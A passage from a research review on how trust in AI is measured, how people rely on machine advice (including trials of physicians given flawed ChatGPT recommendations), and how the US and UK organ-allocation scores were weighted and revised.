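McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but kept the single total. They argued that the answers were consistent enough, with a Cronbach's alpha of about .94. Alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency. For k statements with an average correlation of r, and similar spreads, it is:

α = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

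A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Suppose the five distrust statements correlate at .7 with one another, and the seven trust statements do too, but the correlation between the two kinds is only .3 once the distrust scores are reversed. The average correlation is then about .49, and alpha is still .92.

McGrath and colleagues provide better evidence that scores on the scale depend on what the system is like. In two studies, 540 people read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a phone plan. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system performed well than when it performed badly, and 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher when it acted with integrity than when it did not. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's advice. This is weaker evidence, because someone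 who has just said she can trust an assistant is unlikely to say she would ignore it. The studies did not measure what people actually did.

Trust in these systems was usually associated with a tendency to trust machines, but was mostly unrelated to a general tendency to trust other people. The general readiness to trust that Mayer and colleagues describe may therefore need a separate version for machines.

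Twelve statements are too many for a researcher who wants to track trust minute by minute. McGrath and colleagues therefore tested a three-statement version, which covers whether people feel confident in an AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. It predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale. Its alpha was .97, which implies an average correlation of about .92 between the three statements, so they measure nearly the same thing.

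The short form has no statement about distrust or integrity. Scores still fell when the assistant lacked integrity, so the form can detect a loss of trust. But it can't show whether people doubt a machine's competence or its principles. A triage researcher would need to know which, because a medic might admire how a system assesses injuries but reject its priorities.

These studies show that a scale from the 1990s can distinguish AI that works from AI that plainly fails. This is an easy test, because the mistakes of today's chatbots are usually harder to notice than a wrong answer about the colour of the sky. The scale may also inflate trust ratings, since Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings.

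Researchers have many other scales to choose from and seldom compare them. According to McGrath and colleagues, a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues identified 30 scales but found that researchers most often wrote their own measure, in many cases a single question. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of validated scales, and say that few researchers then check the new version. As a result, scores from different studies can rarely be compared. For example, viewers of the competent chatbot gave it an average of 4.57 out of 7 on Jian's trust statements, and people in *Who is more trustworthy?* gave an AI triage doctor 5.04 out of 7 on four other statements, but these figures do not show which system people trusted more.

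### Which qualities people look for

Mayer and colleagues identify three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. People seem to merge benevolence and integrity when they judge a machine, although the two are easy to tell apart in a person, who may be kind but unprincipled. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the estimated correlation between them was .966, so the researchers combined them as "human-like trust" and scored competence separately. Benevolence and integrity also formed a single factor in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), alongside competence, emotional trust and perceived risk.

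The merger is a problem for anyone assessing a triage system. A commander needs to know whether the system follows principles she accepts, but the system could score high for human-like trust because its tone is friendly.

Counting perceived risk as part of trust also departs from Mayer and colleagues, who treated them as separate. Scharowski and colleagues' results favour separating them. Their viewers rated the car videos as much riskier than the chatbot videos (64 against 27 out of 100), but the type of system explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in trust.

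Some newer questionnaire statements don't measure trust. A scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), tested on 479 people, includes "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs", but someone with no trust in these tools could agree with that. *Talk2AI* (2026) asks people to rate a statement that they generally trust language models but "the final word is always mine". It counts agreement as high trust, though a study of delegation should count it as reluctance to delegate.

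A scale by Moritz Körber instead has people rate the makers of the system. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the scale's 19 statements, including "The developers are trustworthy". This fits Ryan's view that people should place their trust in those who build and deploy AI.

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) used five of Körber's statements to test whether people who trust automation in general also defer to it. The paper defines "algority" as a readiness to treat an algorithm's output as authoritative where one might otherwise defer to a human expert. The survey questioned 610 people between late 2022 and early 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan. Trust in automation correlated at .18 with preferring an AI's judgement in a criminal case, and at .16 with following a navigation system over a friend's route. The paper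 calls trust a "primary factor", but a correlation of .18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation, and the paper concedes that the differences are probably too small to matter in practice. General trust in automation is therefore a weak predictor of which decisions a person would hand over.

### Staff and patients who had used AI triage

In a questionnaire, people can only react to the researchers' statements. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on interviews with 14 staff and 12 patients in Swedish primary care who had used the same triage app. Patients describe their symptoms in an automated chat, and staff receive a report on the symptoms, their urgency and possible diagnoses. The staff remain responsible for the patient's care.

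Much of what participants said about trusting the app concerned other people. The app's report depends on what patients tell it, and some patients had a motive to mislead it. One thought it necessary to "exaggerate your problems to get a place on the priority list", and staff were aware of the problem. Jian's scale would probably not measure this, because a doctor can find an app dependable and still doubt its report on a patient who is desperate to be seen.

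Many participants, especially patients, saw no need to question the app because it belonged to a health service they trusted. They counted on professionals to catch its mistakes. But some staff said they read the app's output mainly out of respect for the patients who had typed it in. One patient, whose doctor asked all the questions again, concluded that nobody had saved or forwarded the answers. Patients' trust in the app therefore depended partly on a human check that staff did not always make.

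Steerling and colleagues also list "alignment with clinical expertise" as an influence on trust. Staff and patients wanted the app to consider a person's whole situation, and disliked its rigid questions. A patient in severe pain was offended when the app requested a pain rating, and a psychologist wanted to choose the right moment to ask about suicide. This kind of alignment differs from the similarity that an alignment score measures. None of the interviewees quoted objected to which patients the app would prioritize.

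Doctors, nurses and other staff also said that it takes long experience to avoid trusting the app blindly, but some worried that experienced colleagues trust their own habits just as blindly. These interviews cannot show how common any of the views are, because managers suggested which staff to approach and only 12 of the 71 patients who left contact details took part.

### Which roles people would give to AI

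*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), published in *AI & Society*, draws on a far larger survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. The answers date from July and August 2023, so they reflect opinions about much weaker systems than today's. The table shows how many people somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement about each role.

| Role | What people agreed to | Average of countries | Lowest and highest country |
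|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI companion for support with daily tasks | 75.7% | 50.8%, 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Use an AI service to talk through a minor problem | 60.6% | 33.0%, 85.9% |
| Teacher | Let an AI teacher teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9%, 77.4% |
| Doctor | Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6%, 71.3% |

Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to use AI in roles where mistakes are serious and someone must answer for them. This is plausible, but the wording may explain part of the ranking. The two most popular statements use the phrase "I would use", while the other two use "I would let". Using a companion for daily tasks gives it very little authority, and the mental-health statement refers only to a "minor" challenge. Researchers could test this by using the same verb for all four roles.

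People who accepted AI in one role tended to accept it in the others, so the answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of acceptance. The predicted share willing to accept an AI diagnosis was 30 per cent among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, and 55 per cent among those one standard deviation above.

This predictor warrants caution for two reasons. It measures trust in online information rather than trust in AI, which the analysis did not include. The article also describes the scale inconsistently, labelling the top answer "completely trust" but stating that higher scores mean less trust. The researchers presumably reversed the scores before their analysis, though they do not say so.

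Women were less willing than men to delegate every role, with the largest gap for the role of doctor (35 per cent of women against 49 per cent of men). Differences between countries were larger, reaching nearly 30 percentage points even after adjustment for gender and individual attitudes, with Egypt among the most willing and France among the least. Yankouskaya and colleagues discuss culture and trust in institutions as possible causes but did not test them.

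National habits in answering surveys could also contribute. Agreeing with any of the four statements counted as willingness, so a country where people readily agree with any statement would seem open to AI. The researchers also warn that online samples often include too many urban and educated people, which may have inflated the results.

None of the four statements is about a difficult decision. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and the patient who accepts an AI doctor takes the risk herself. In triage, the system's choice can also move someone else back in the queue. A person could reasonably accept an AI diagnosis and still object to a machine deciding who waits.

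### What the answers refer to

When a survey asks about "AI" without naming a system, one person may think of a symptom checker and another of ChatGPT. The word itself also affects the answers. In the first experiment of *Who is more trustworthy?*, 191 people read a consultation about headaches with either a human or an AI triage doctor. Only the doctor's picture and name differed, but average trust was 6.09 out of 7 for the human and 5.04 for the AI. This result could accurately be reported as people trusting AI triage, since 5.04 is well above the midpoint, or as people trusting it less than a doctor. The trust score also averages honesty with professional ability, so it does not show whether people doubted the AI's honesty or its ability.

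As in the alignment experiments, a high score does not show that trust is warranted. Scharowski and colleagues could check this because they knew which chatbot answered correctly. Trust averaged 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the other, so people noticed the difference. Researchers cannot check this for difficult decisions, which have no agreed right answer. The survey of 35 countries did not cover a particular system, so nobody can tell whether 45 per cent is too many or too few people to accept an AI doctor.

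## Experiments on how people act on machine advice

Psychologists who study advice record what people do with it, because someone who says in a survey that she would accept an AI doctor has not had to act on its diagnosis. Most of their experiments concern facts, such as a stranger's weight or a patient's illness, so the researchers can also check whether following the advice was a good idea.

### Four measures of reliance

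The weight of advice measures how far a person's numerical estimate moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance she moves from her first answer toward the advice. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds. A participant who first guesses 143 pounds and then changes her answer to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the estimate, so she gives the advice a weight of 0.45.

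If two people are equally good at guessing, each should usually move halfway towards the other's guess, because their errors partly cancel out. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that people moved 32 per cent of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality.

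A medic choosing between two casualties cannot move partway towards a system's advice. For choices like this, researchers use the switching rate, which is how often a person changes her mind when the advice differs from her first choice. Suppose she decides 20 cases, then sees the system's advice, which differs from hers in eight. If she switches in two of the eight, her switching rate is 25 per cent. Her agreement rate, the share of all cases in which her final choice matches the advice, is 70 per cent (14 out of 20), mostly because she and the system agreed on 12 cases from the start.

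Delegation is simpler to count. If the participant can hand each of the 20 cases to the system before it answers, and hands over six, her delegation rate is 30 per cent. She decides using only the system's description and past performance.

Unlike these rates, appropriate reliance shows whether she relied on the system when she should have, because it counts accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice separately. In this invented example, two nurses each see 15 suggestions, 11 right and four wrong.

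| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 11 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 80% |
| Second nurse | 9 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 80% |

Both nurses end up agreeing with the system 12 times, but the first reacts appropriately to 14 suggestions and the second to only 10. The second nurse over-relies on the system when it is wrong and under-relies on it when it is right.

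Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing which suggestions were right, but difficult decisions have no agreed right answer. A researcher could still ask a medic some days later, when she has had time to reflect, which suggestions she wishes she had followed, and count those as right. This would measure her reliance against her own considered judgement.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who had to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

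Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference. In the weight-guessing experiment, all 202 participants saw the same advice, the average guess of 415 earlier participants, which was off by one pound. Some read that it was the average of other people's guesses. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses, which was also true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants told about the algorithm and 0.30 among the others. Even 0.45 was probably too low, since an average of 415 guesses is usually much better than one person's guess.

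People also gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people when they forecast how high songs would chart and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict how participants had responded in the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups chose the algorithm more often than a human forecast. The aversion was a reaction to seeing an algorithm make mistakes, though later authors often cited it as a general distrust of algorithms. The preference for algorithms also depends on the alternative, and it weakened when Logg and colleagues made participants' own estimates the alternative. People who prefer their own forecast to an algorithm's may be overconfident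 rather than distrustful of algorithms.

National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. The intended users of a triage system may also rely on it too little, because they are experts with confidence in their own judgement and will sooner or later see the system make a mistake.

In "People are averse to machines making moral decisions", Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought that machines cannot fully think or feel. They objected less if the machine only gave advice. These studies mostly measured what people would permit machines to do, whereas Logg's experiments measured what people did with advice.

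*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools hundreds of such results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It argues that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and also see no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. In those cases, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. In all others, they preferred humans by 0.50. If opinions follow bell curves, a preference of 0.27 for AI means that a random person judging the AI will be more favourable than a random person judging the human about 58 per cent of the time. A preference of 0.50 for humans means that the person judging the human will be more favourable about 64 per cent of the time.

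Results vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis with a different cutoff between high and low perceptions. The average preference for AI in the favourable cases was then 0.20, but 80 per cent of new studies would be expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. A new study could therefore meet both conditions and still find a mild preference for humans.

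A triage system might well fail the second condition. A patient may accept that a machine reads vital signs better than a tired medic and still want somebody to consider her particular case. Matching the system to a commander's attributes would not obviously help, because it tailors the decision to the commander rather than the patient.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled experiments on 76,142 people and found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. It argues that this resistance varies with context, is changing rapidly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

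Studies differ in whether participants have to act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no significant preference when they only evaluated it as bystanders. Similarly, *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Both results suggest that ratings overstate people's willingness to follow a machine. In the Moment's participants were closer to bystanders, since they judged decisions that someone else had already made.

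### Moral judgements that people attribute to a machine

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had adults rate moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4 without saying which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. They could then tell the two apart more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed better.

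*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which Google DeepMind lists among its publications, found that people agreed less with a justification when they believed it came from an AI, whether or not it did. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. They guessed the source of each one and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral scenarios they favoured those from the models.

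This does not quite prove that the belief caused the disagreement. Participants formed the belief themselves, and someone who dislikes a justification may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues report that people tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits, and suggest that people expect AI to reason that way. Randomly assigning the labels "human" and "AI" would test whether believing that a machine wrote a justification makes people disagree with it.

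The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. They were particularly wary of AI advice based on utilitarian principles. Advice to send the medic to whichever casualty is easiest to save is utilitarian, so a commander who agrees with it may be more comfortable hearing it from a colleague than from an AI system.

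People's willingness to accept AI also depends on its role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about AI either making moral decisions or checking that others comply with moral rules. The preference for AI was about a third of a standard deviation higher for checking. Of those asked about checking, 35 per cent mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those asked about moral decisions. By this reasoning, people might accept a program that warns a surgeon when he treats a soldier from his own unit before a more badly wounded prisoner, even if they would object to the program choosing the patient.

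People can be influenced by AI's moral advice even when they are reluctant to trust it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how far people's moral judgements conformed to those of other humans and to those of an AI that gave reasons. The difference was not significant, though a larger study might find a significant one. The paper warns that reasoned justifications can make an AI seem purely rational and unbiased, and so lead people to set aside moral views based on their own culture and experience.

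### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

The most direct test is to give the same people a trust questionnaire and a chance to take advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine that they worked in a university's student support office. Participants saw the records of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. For each student, they were shown a suggested answer that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance so that 11 were right and four were wrong.

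About half of the participants saw the suggestion at once, and the others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answers. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which consisted of the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

Stated trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate and the switching rate, so it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues conclude that questionnaires and behaviour measure different things, since two measures of the same thing should correlate at .5 at least or, by a stricter standard, .7.

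Part of the gap is noise, because each agreement rate comes from only 15 decisions. If every participant had the same 73.3 per cent chance of accepting each suggestion, luck alone would give the rates a standard deviation of up to 11.4 percentage points (√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15)). The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. Much of the difference between participants could therefore be luck, which no questionnaire can predict. Switching rates varied more than luck would explain. Assuming about six initial disagreements per person, a rough correction for noise raises the correlation between trust and switching from .25 to about .4, which is a real link but still too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

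Better evidence that trust and reliance differ comes from changes that affected only one of them. Among participants who answered before seeing the suggestion, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the suggestion at once, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Yet explanations had no reliable effect on whether people took the advice. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the suggestions just as much.

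Answering first also changed behaviour without changing average trust. It raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 58 per cent, which a questionnaire would not have shown.

That last result is surprising, because making people commit to an answer is supposed to protect them from bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance, and Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes physicians and lay people who deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The student experiment had only four wrong suggestions, the same four for everyone, so its result may depend on those particular students. On balance, the evidence still favours letting clinicians decide before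 they see the advice.

Participants in the student experiment were not good at telling right advice from wrong. Their average agreement rate and final accuracy were both about 73 per cent, which implies that they accepted roughly 82 per cent of the right suggestions and about half of the wrong ones. They would have been just as accurate if they had accepted every suggestion without reading the records.

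Earlier studies also found weak links or none between stated trust and reliance, according to Spillner and colleagues. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that a stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether or how people used them. Questionnaire answers and behaviour are therefore only weakly related, which limits what the alignment experiments can show. Among military medical staff, alignment correlated with trust ratings at about .22. If trust correlates with reliance at .25, and alignment affects reliance only through stated trust, alignment would correlate with reliance at about .06 (.22 × .25). Alignment may also affect people's choices directly, as the 85 per cent preference for aligned systems suggests, but researchers would have to measure reliance to find out.

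The gap between what people say and what they do seems to widen after a machine makes mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that most measured attitudes or intentions. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors. Trust ratings fell after the errors, but reliance fell less. None of the six formally tested calibration. One experiment is weak evidence, but together with the meta-analyses it suggests that people are slower both to start and to stop relying on a machine than their answers imply.

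Delegating a decision is different from accepting an answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both in the same 23 expert players, who teamed up with 16 AI agents in 24 matches of a question-answering game. The players made 387 decisions about whether to delegate a question unseen and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer. The teams did better than either humans or AI alone. Players failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.7 per cent of opportunities and followed misleading ones in 1.5 per cent.

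Players did much worse when an AI suggestion matched their wrong first answer. Under-reliance on correct suggestions then rose to 60.7 per cent, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. This is a risk for any system built to resemble its user. A system that shares a commander's priorities need not share her factual errors, but if it usually agrees with her, it may make her less willing to listen when somebody else is right. The models' stated confidence was close to useless for showing who was right when players and AI disagreed.

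People also rely on machines for reasons other than trust. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to separate food facts from myths and let them see ChatGPT's verdict and explanation if they wished. People who tend to leave decisions to others asked for the verdict more often, spent less time on the explanation and reported relying more on ChatGPT. A high delegation rate may therefore reflect a medic's preference not to decide, which is understandable when the choice is between two lives, rather than confidence in the system.

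### Eye movements and bodily signals

Two nurses may accept the same machine suggestion, one after checking the patient's vital signs and the other without looking. Their agreement rates would be identical, but an eye tracker would record the difference. "Keep Your Scanners Peeled" (Hergeth and colleagues, 2016) found that the more drivers trusted an automated car, the less often they checked on it. Eye tracking also shows when a person's vigilance changes, without the need to interrupt them with questions.

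Heart rate and sweating are harder to interpret because they measure arousal. A medic's pulse may rise because she doubts the machine or because a casualty is dying. These signals can add detail to a study that also records her choices, but they cannot replace that record. Reading time, which Mei and colleagues measured, is easier to record and gives some indication of how carefully people check advice, though tiredness can also slow reading.

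### Doctors who received wrong advice

The clearest medical evidence on over-reliance comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources.

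Twenty-two of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then scored the diagnostic reasoning. They considered the diagnoses the doctor proposed, the evidence given for and against them, and which tests or other steps should come next.

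| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The scores average all six cases, so wrong advice probably did more harm in the cases where it appeared than the difference between the groups' averages suggests. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 62 per cent on the three with wrong advice (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), or 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT's advice.

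Qazi and colleagues call this automation bias, an over-reliance on machine output. But wrong information from any source might have the same effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a respected colleague will also make more mistakes. The trial cannot show whether it mattered that the errors came from a machine, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. Testing this would take a third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name, much as Logg and colleagues gave identical advice two different labels.

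The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

A hospital about to install a system, though, needs to know how many of the system's errors will get past the doctors who are supposed to catch them. In this trial many did, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice. Whether the doctors would have believed a colleague too matters less to the hospital, unless the alternative to the system is a colleague who makes the same errors.

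Experience offers some protection against wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the radiologists would have followed a human's wrong suggestions as readily, because none were presented as coming from a human. But the size of the fall suggests that a doctor's final approval is a weak safeguard, particularly when the doctor is inexperienced.

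Warnings can improve decisions made with machine advice. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both derived from three other language models. The treatment group scored significantly higher.

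Such a light could warn a medic that the system has misjudged how fast the woman is bleeding. The choice between her and the man has no correct answer, so there the light could at most show that the models disagree and leave the medic to decide.

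## Records from systems in use

Hospitals already use scores that contain ethical weights to decide who receives a donated organ. Unlike experiments, these systems leave records of what happened to real patients.

In the United States, a computer ranks patients waiting for lungs by a composite allocation score from 0 to 100. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, introduced the score in March 2023. The earlier rules first sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type at hospitals within 250 nautical miles, and compared urgency only within each group. When OPTN asked for feedback on replacing those rules, it pointed out that a patient just outside a zone boundary could lose out to others just inside it, no matter how urgently that patient needed lungs.

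### How the lung score ranks two patients

The table shows the weights of the score's eight components before and after a recent change. It also gives the points for two imaginary patients from the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, published by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplantation. All figures are rounded.

| Component | Old weight | Present weight | Patient aged 16 | Patient aged 69 |
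|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Antibodies against donors' tissue | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
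| Nearness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 67.6 | 40.7 |

Each component has a rating from 0 to 1, which the computer multiplies by the weight. For adults and teenagers, the urgency rating is:

(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days out of the next 365 that the patient can expect to live without a transplant. The 69-year-old can expect 200 days, which gives a rating of 0.137, or 3.2 points (0.137 × 23.6). The 16-year-old can expect 347 days and gets almost no points for urgency.

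The 16-year-old still receives the first offer. Being under 18 is worth 18.9 points, and much of the remaining lead comes from biological traits that make a match hard to find. This patient is 91 centimetres tall and has antibodies against all but one donor in a million, so another suitable pair of lungs may never come. The 69-year-old is in more danger and once donated an organ, but these two advantages add up to less than 8 points. A doctor who always puts the patient in the gravest danger first would offer the lungs to the 69-year-old.

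The shape of each scale affects a patient's score, as does its weight. The urgency curve is steepest near death, so losing ten days of expected life adds 1.9 points for a patient with 20 days left but only 0.1 for one with 347. HRSA acknowledges that these shapes can be based on value judgements as well as data.

The score is a formula, not a learning system. Statisticians estimated its survival predictions from data on past patients, but OPTN's policy lists the coefficients and weights, which change only when officials revise them. Anyone with the guide and a patient's medical data can check a score by hand, but no one can check a language model's choice between two casualties that way.

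### How the public helped set the weights

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, inviting patients, professionals and other members of the public to compare the goals of allocation in pairs and judge how much more one mattered than the other. If urgency and nearness were the only goals, judging urgency three times as important would give it a weight of 0.75 and nearness a weight of 0.25. With more goals, a program fits the weights to all of a person's comparisons.

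These preferences only partly determined the final weights. Valapour et al. report that several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from choices, gave 15 per cent to biology and 20 per cent to patient access (the points for children and past donors). The policy kept biology at 15 per cent but raised patient access to 25. The committee wanted to know more about the consequences of weighting urgency, survival after transplant and nearness, so Valapour et al. simulated how different weights for these would affect patients and hospitals.

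The simulations were a sensible addition because people can say how much they care about children but can hardly foresee how many more patients will die if nearness counts for 15 per cent instead of 10. The process also came closer to considered judgement than a set of triage probes, since participants compared the goals openly and the public could comment on the resulting policy. Its weights determine the order in which real patients receive offers, whereas those from the kidney-exchange survey only broke ties in a simulation.

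### What changed after 2023

Deaths on the lung transplant waiting list have dropped under the new composite allocation score. Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University studied 24,368 patients listed since February 2015, according to OR Manager's *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (2025). Respiratory Therapy reports that the most urgent 5 per cent were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before November 2017.

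The score may account for only part of the improvement. OPTN had already changed the geographic rules in 2017, and the supply of donor lungs and the technology for preserving them have changed since then. It is also too early to judge whether the score improves five-year survival as promised, because its first recipients will not reach five years after transplant until March 2028.

The first correction concerned patients with blood type O, who can accept organs only from type O donors, although those donors' organs suit everyone else too. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha says that transplants for type O patients fell unexpectedly after the launch. He attributes this to the loss of priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor, an effect the simulations had underestimated. In September 2023, OPTN rescaled the blood-type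 points so that type O received the full 5, and the transplant rate improved. Without this rescaling, today's formula would give type O only 17 per cent of the points available for blood type, even with the same weight on that component.

The second correction is still in dispute. Organisations that place organs sometimes offer lungs out of order, to someone further down the ranking. In October 2025, HRSA reported that this had become more common since the score was introduced. On 20 November, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on nearness from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by about 6 per cent. OPTN expects shorter journeys to make the ranking easier to follow, but does not expect them to end out-of-order offers. The new weights are in force while the proposal goes through the normal process, which included public comments in May 2026.

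This change can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose two adults differ only in urgency and distance from the donor. One can expect to live 100 days without a transplant and is 750 nautical miles away, while the other can expect to live 200 days and is 40 nautical miles away. On today's distance scale, the more urgent patient would lead by 1.5 points under the old weights but trail by 1.3 under the new ones.

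Patients and doctors who commented on the change were angry. Several said that OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed it. William Simmons, who nearly died waiting for his transplant, cited a letter in which 17 patient organisations warned that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that departures from the ranking had already fallen to their earlier level, and that officials should have enforced the existing rules.

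The board treated the departures as a sign that the ranking was hard to follow, while critics blamed people for not following it. The number of departures doesn't show which view is right. It would help to know the reason for each departure and what happened to the patients the organisations passed over.

### The liver score and younger patients

The British dispute is about what a score should predict. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score is a patient's predicted survival with the liver minus predicted survival without it (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, 2023). The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The scheme aimed to gain more life-years and reduce deaths on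 the waiting list (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*).

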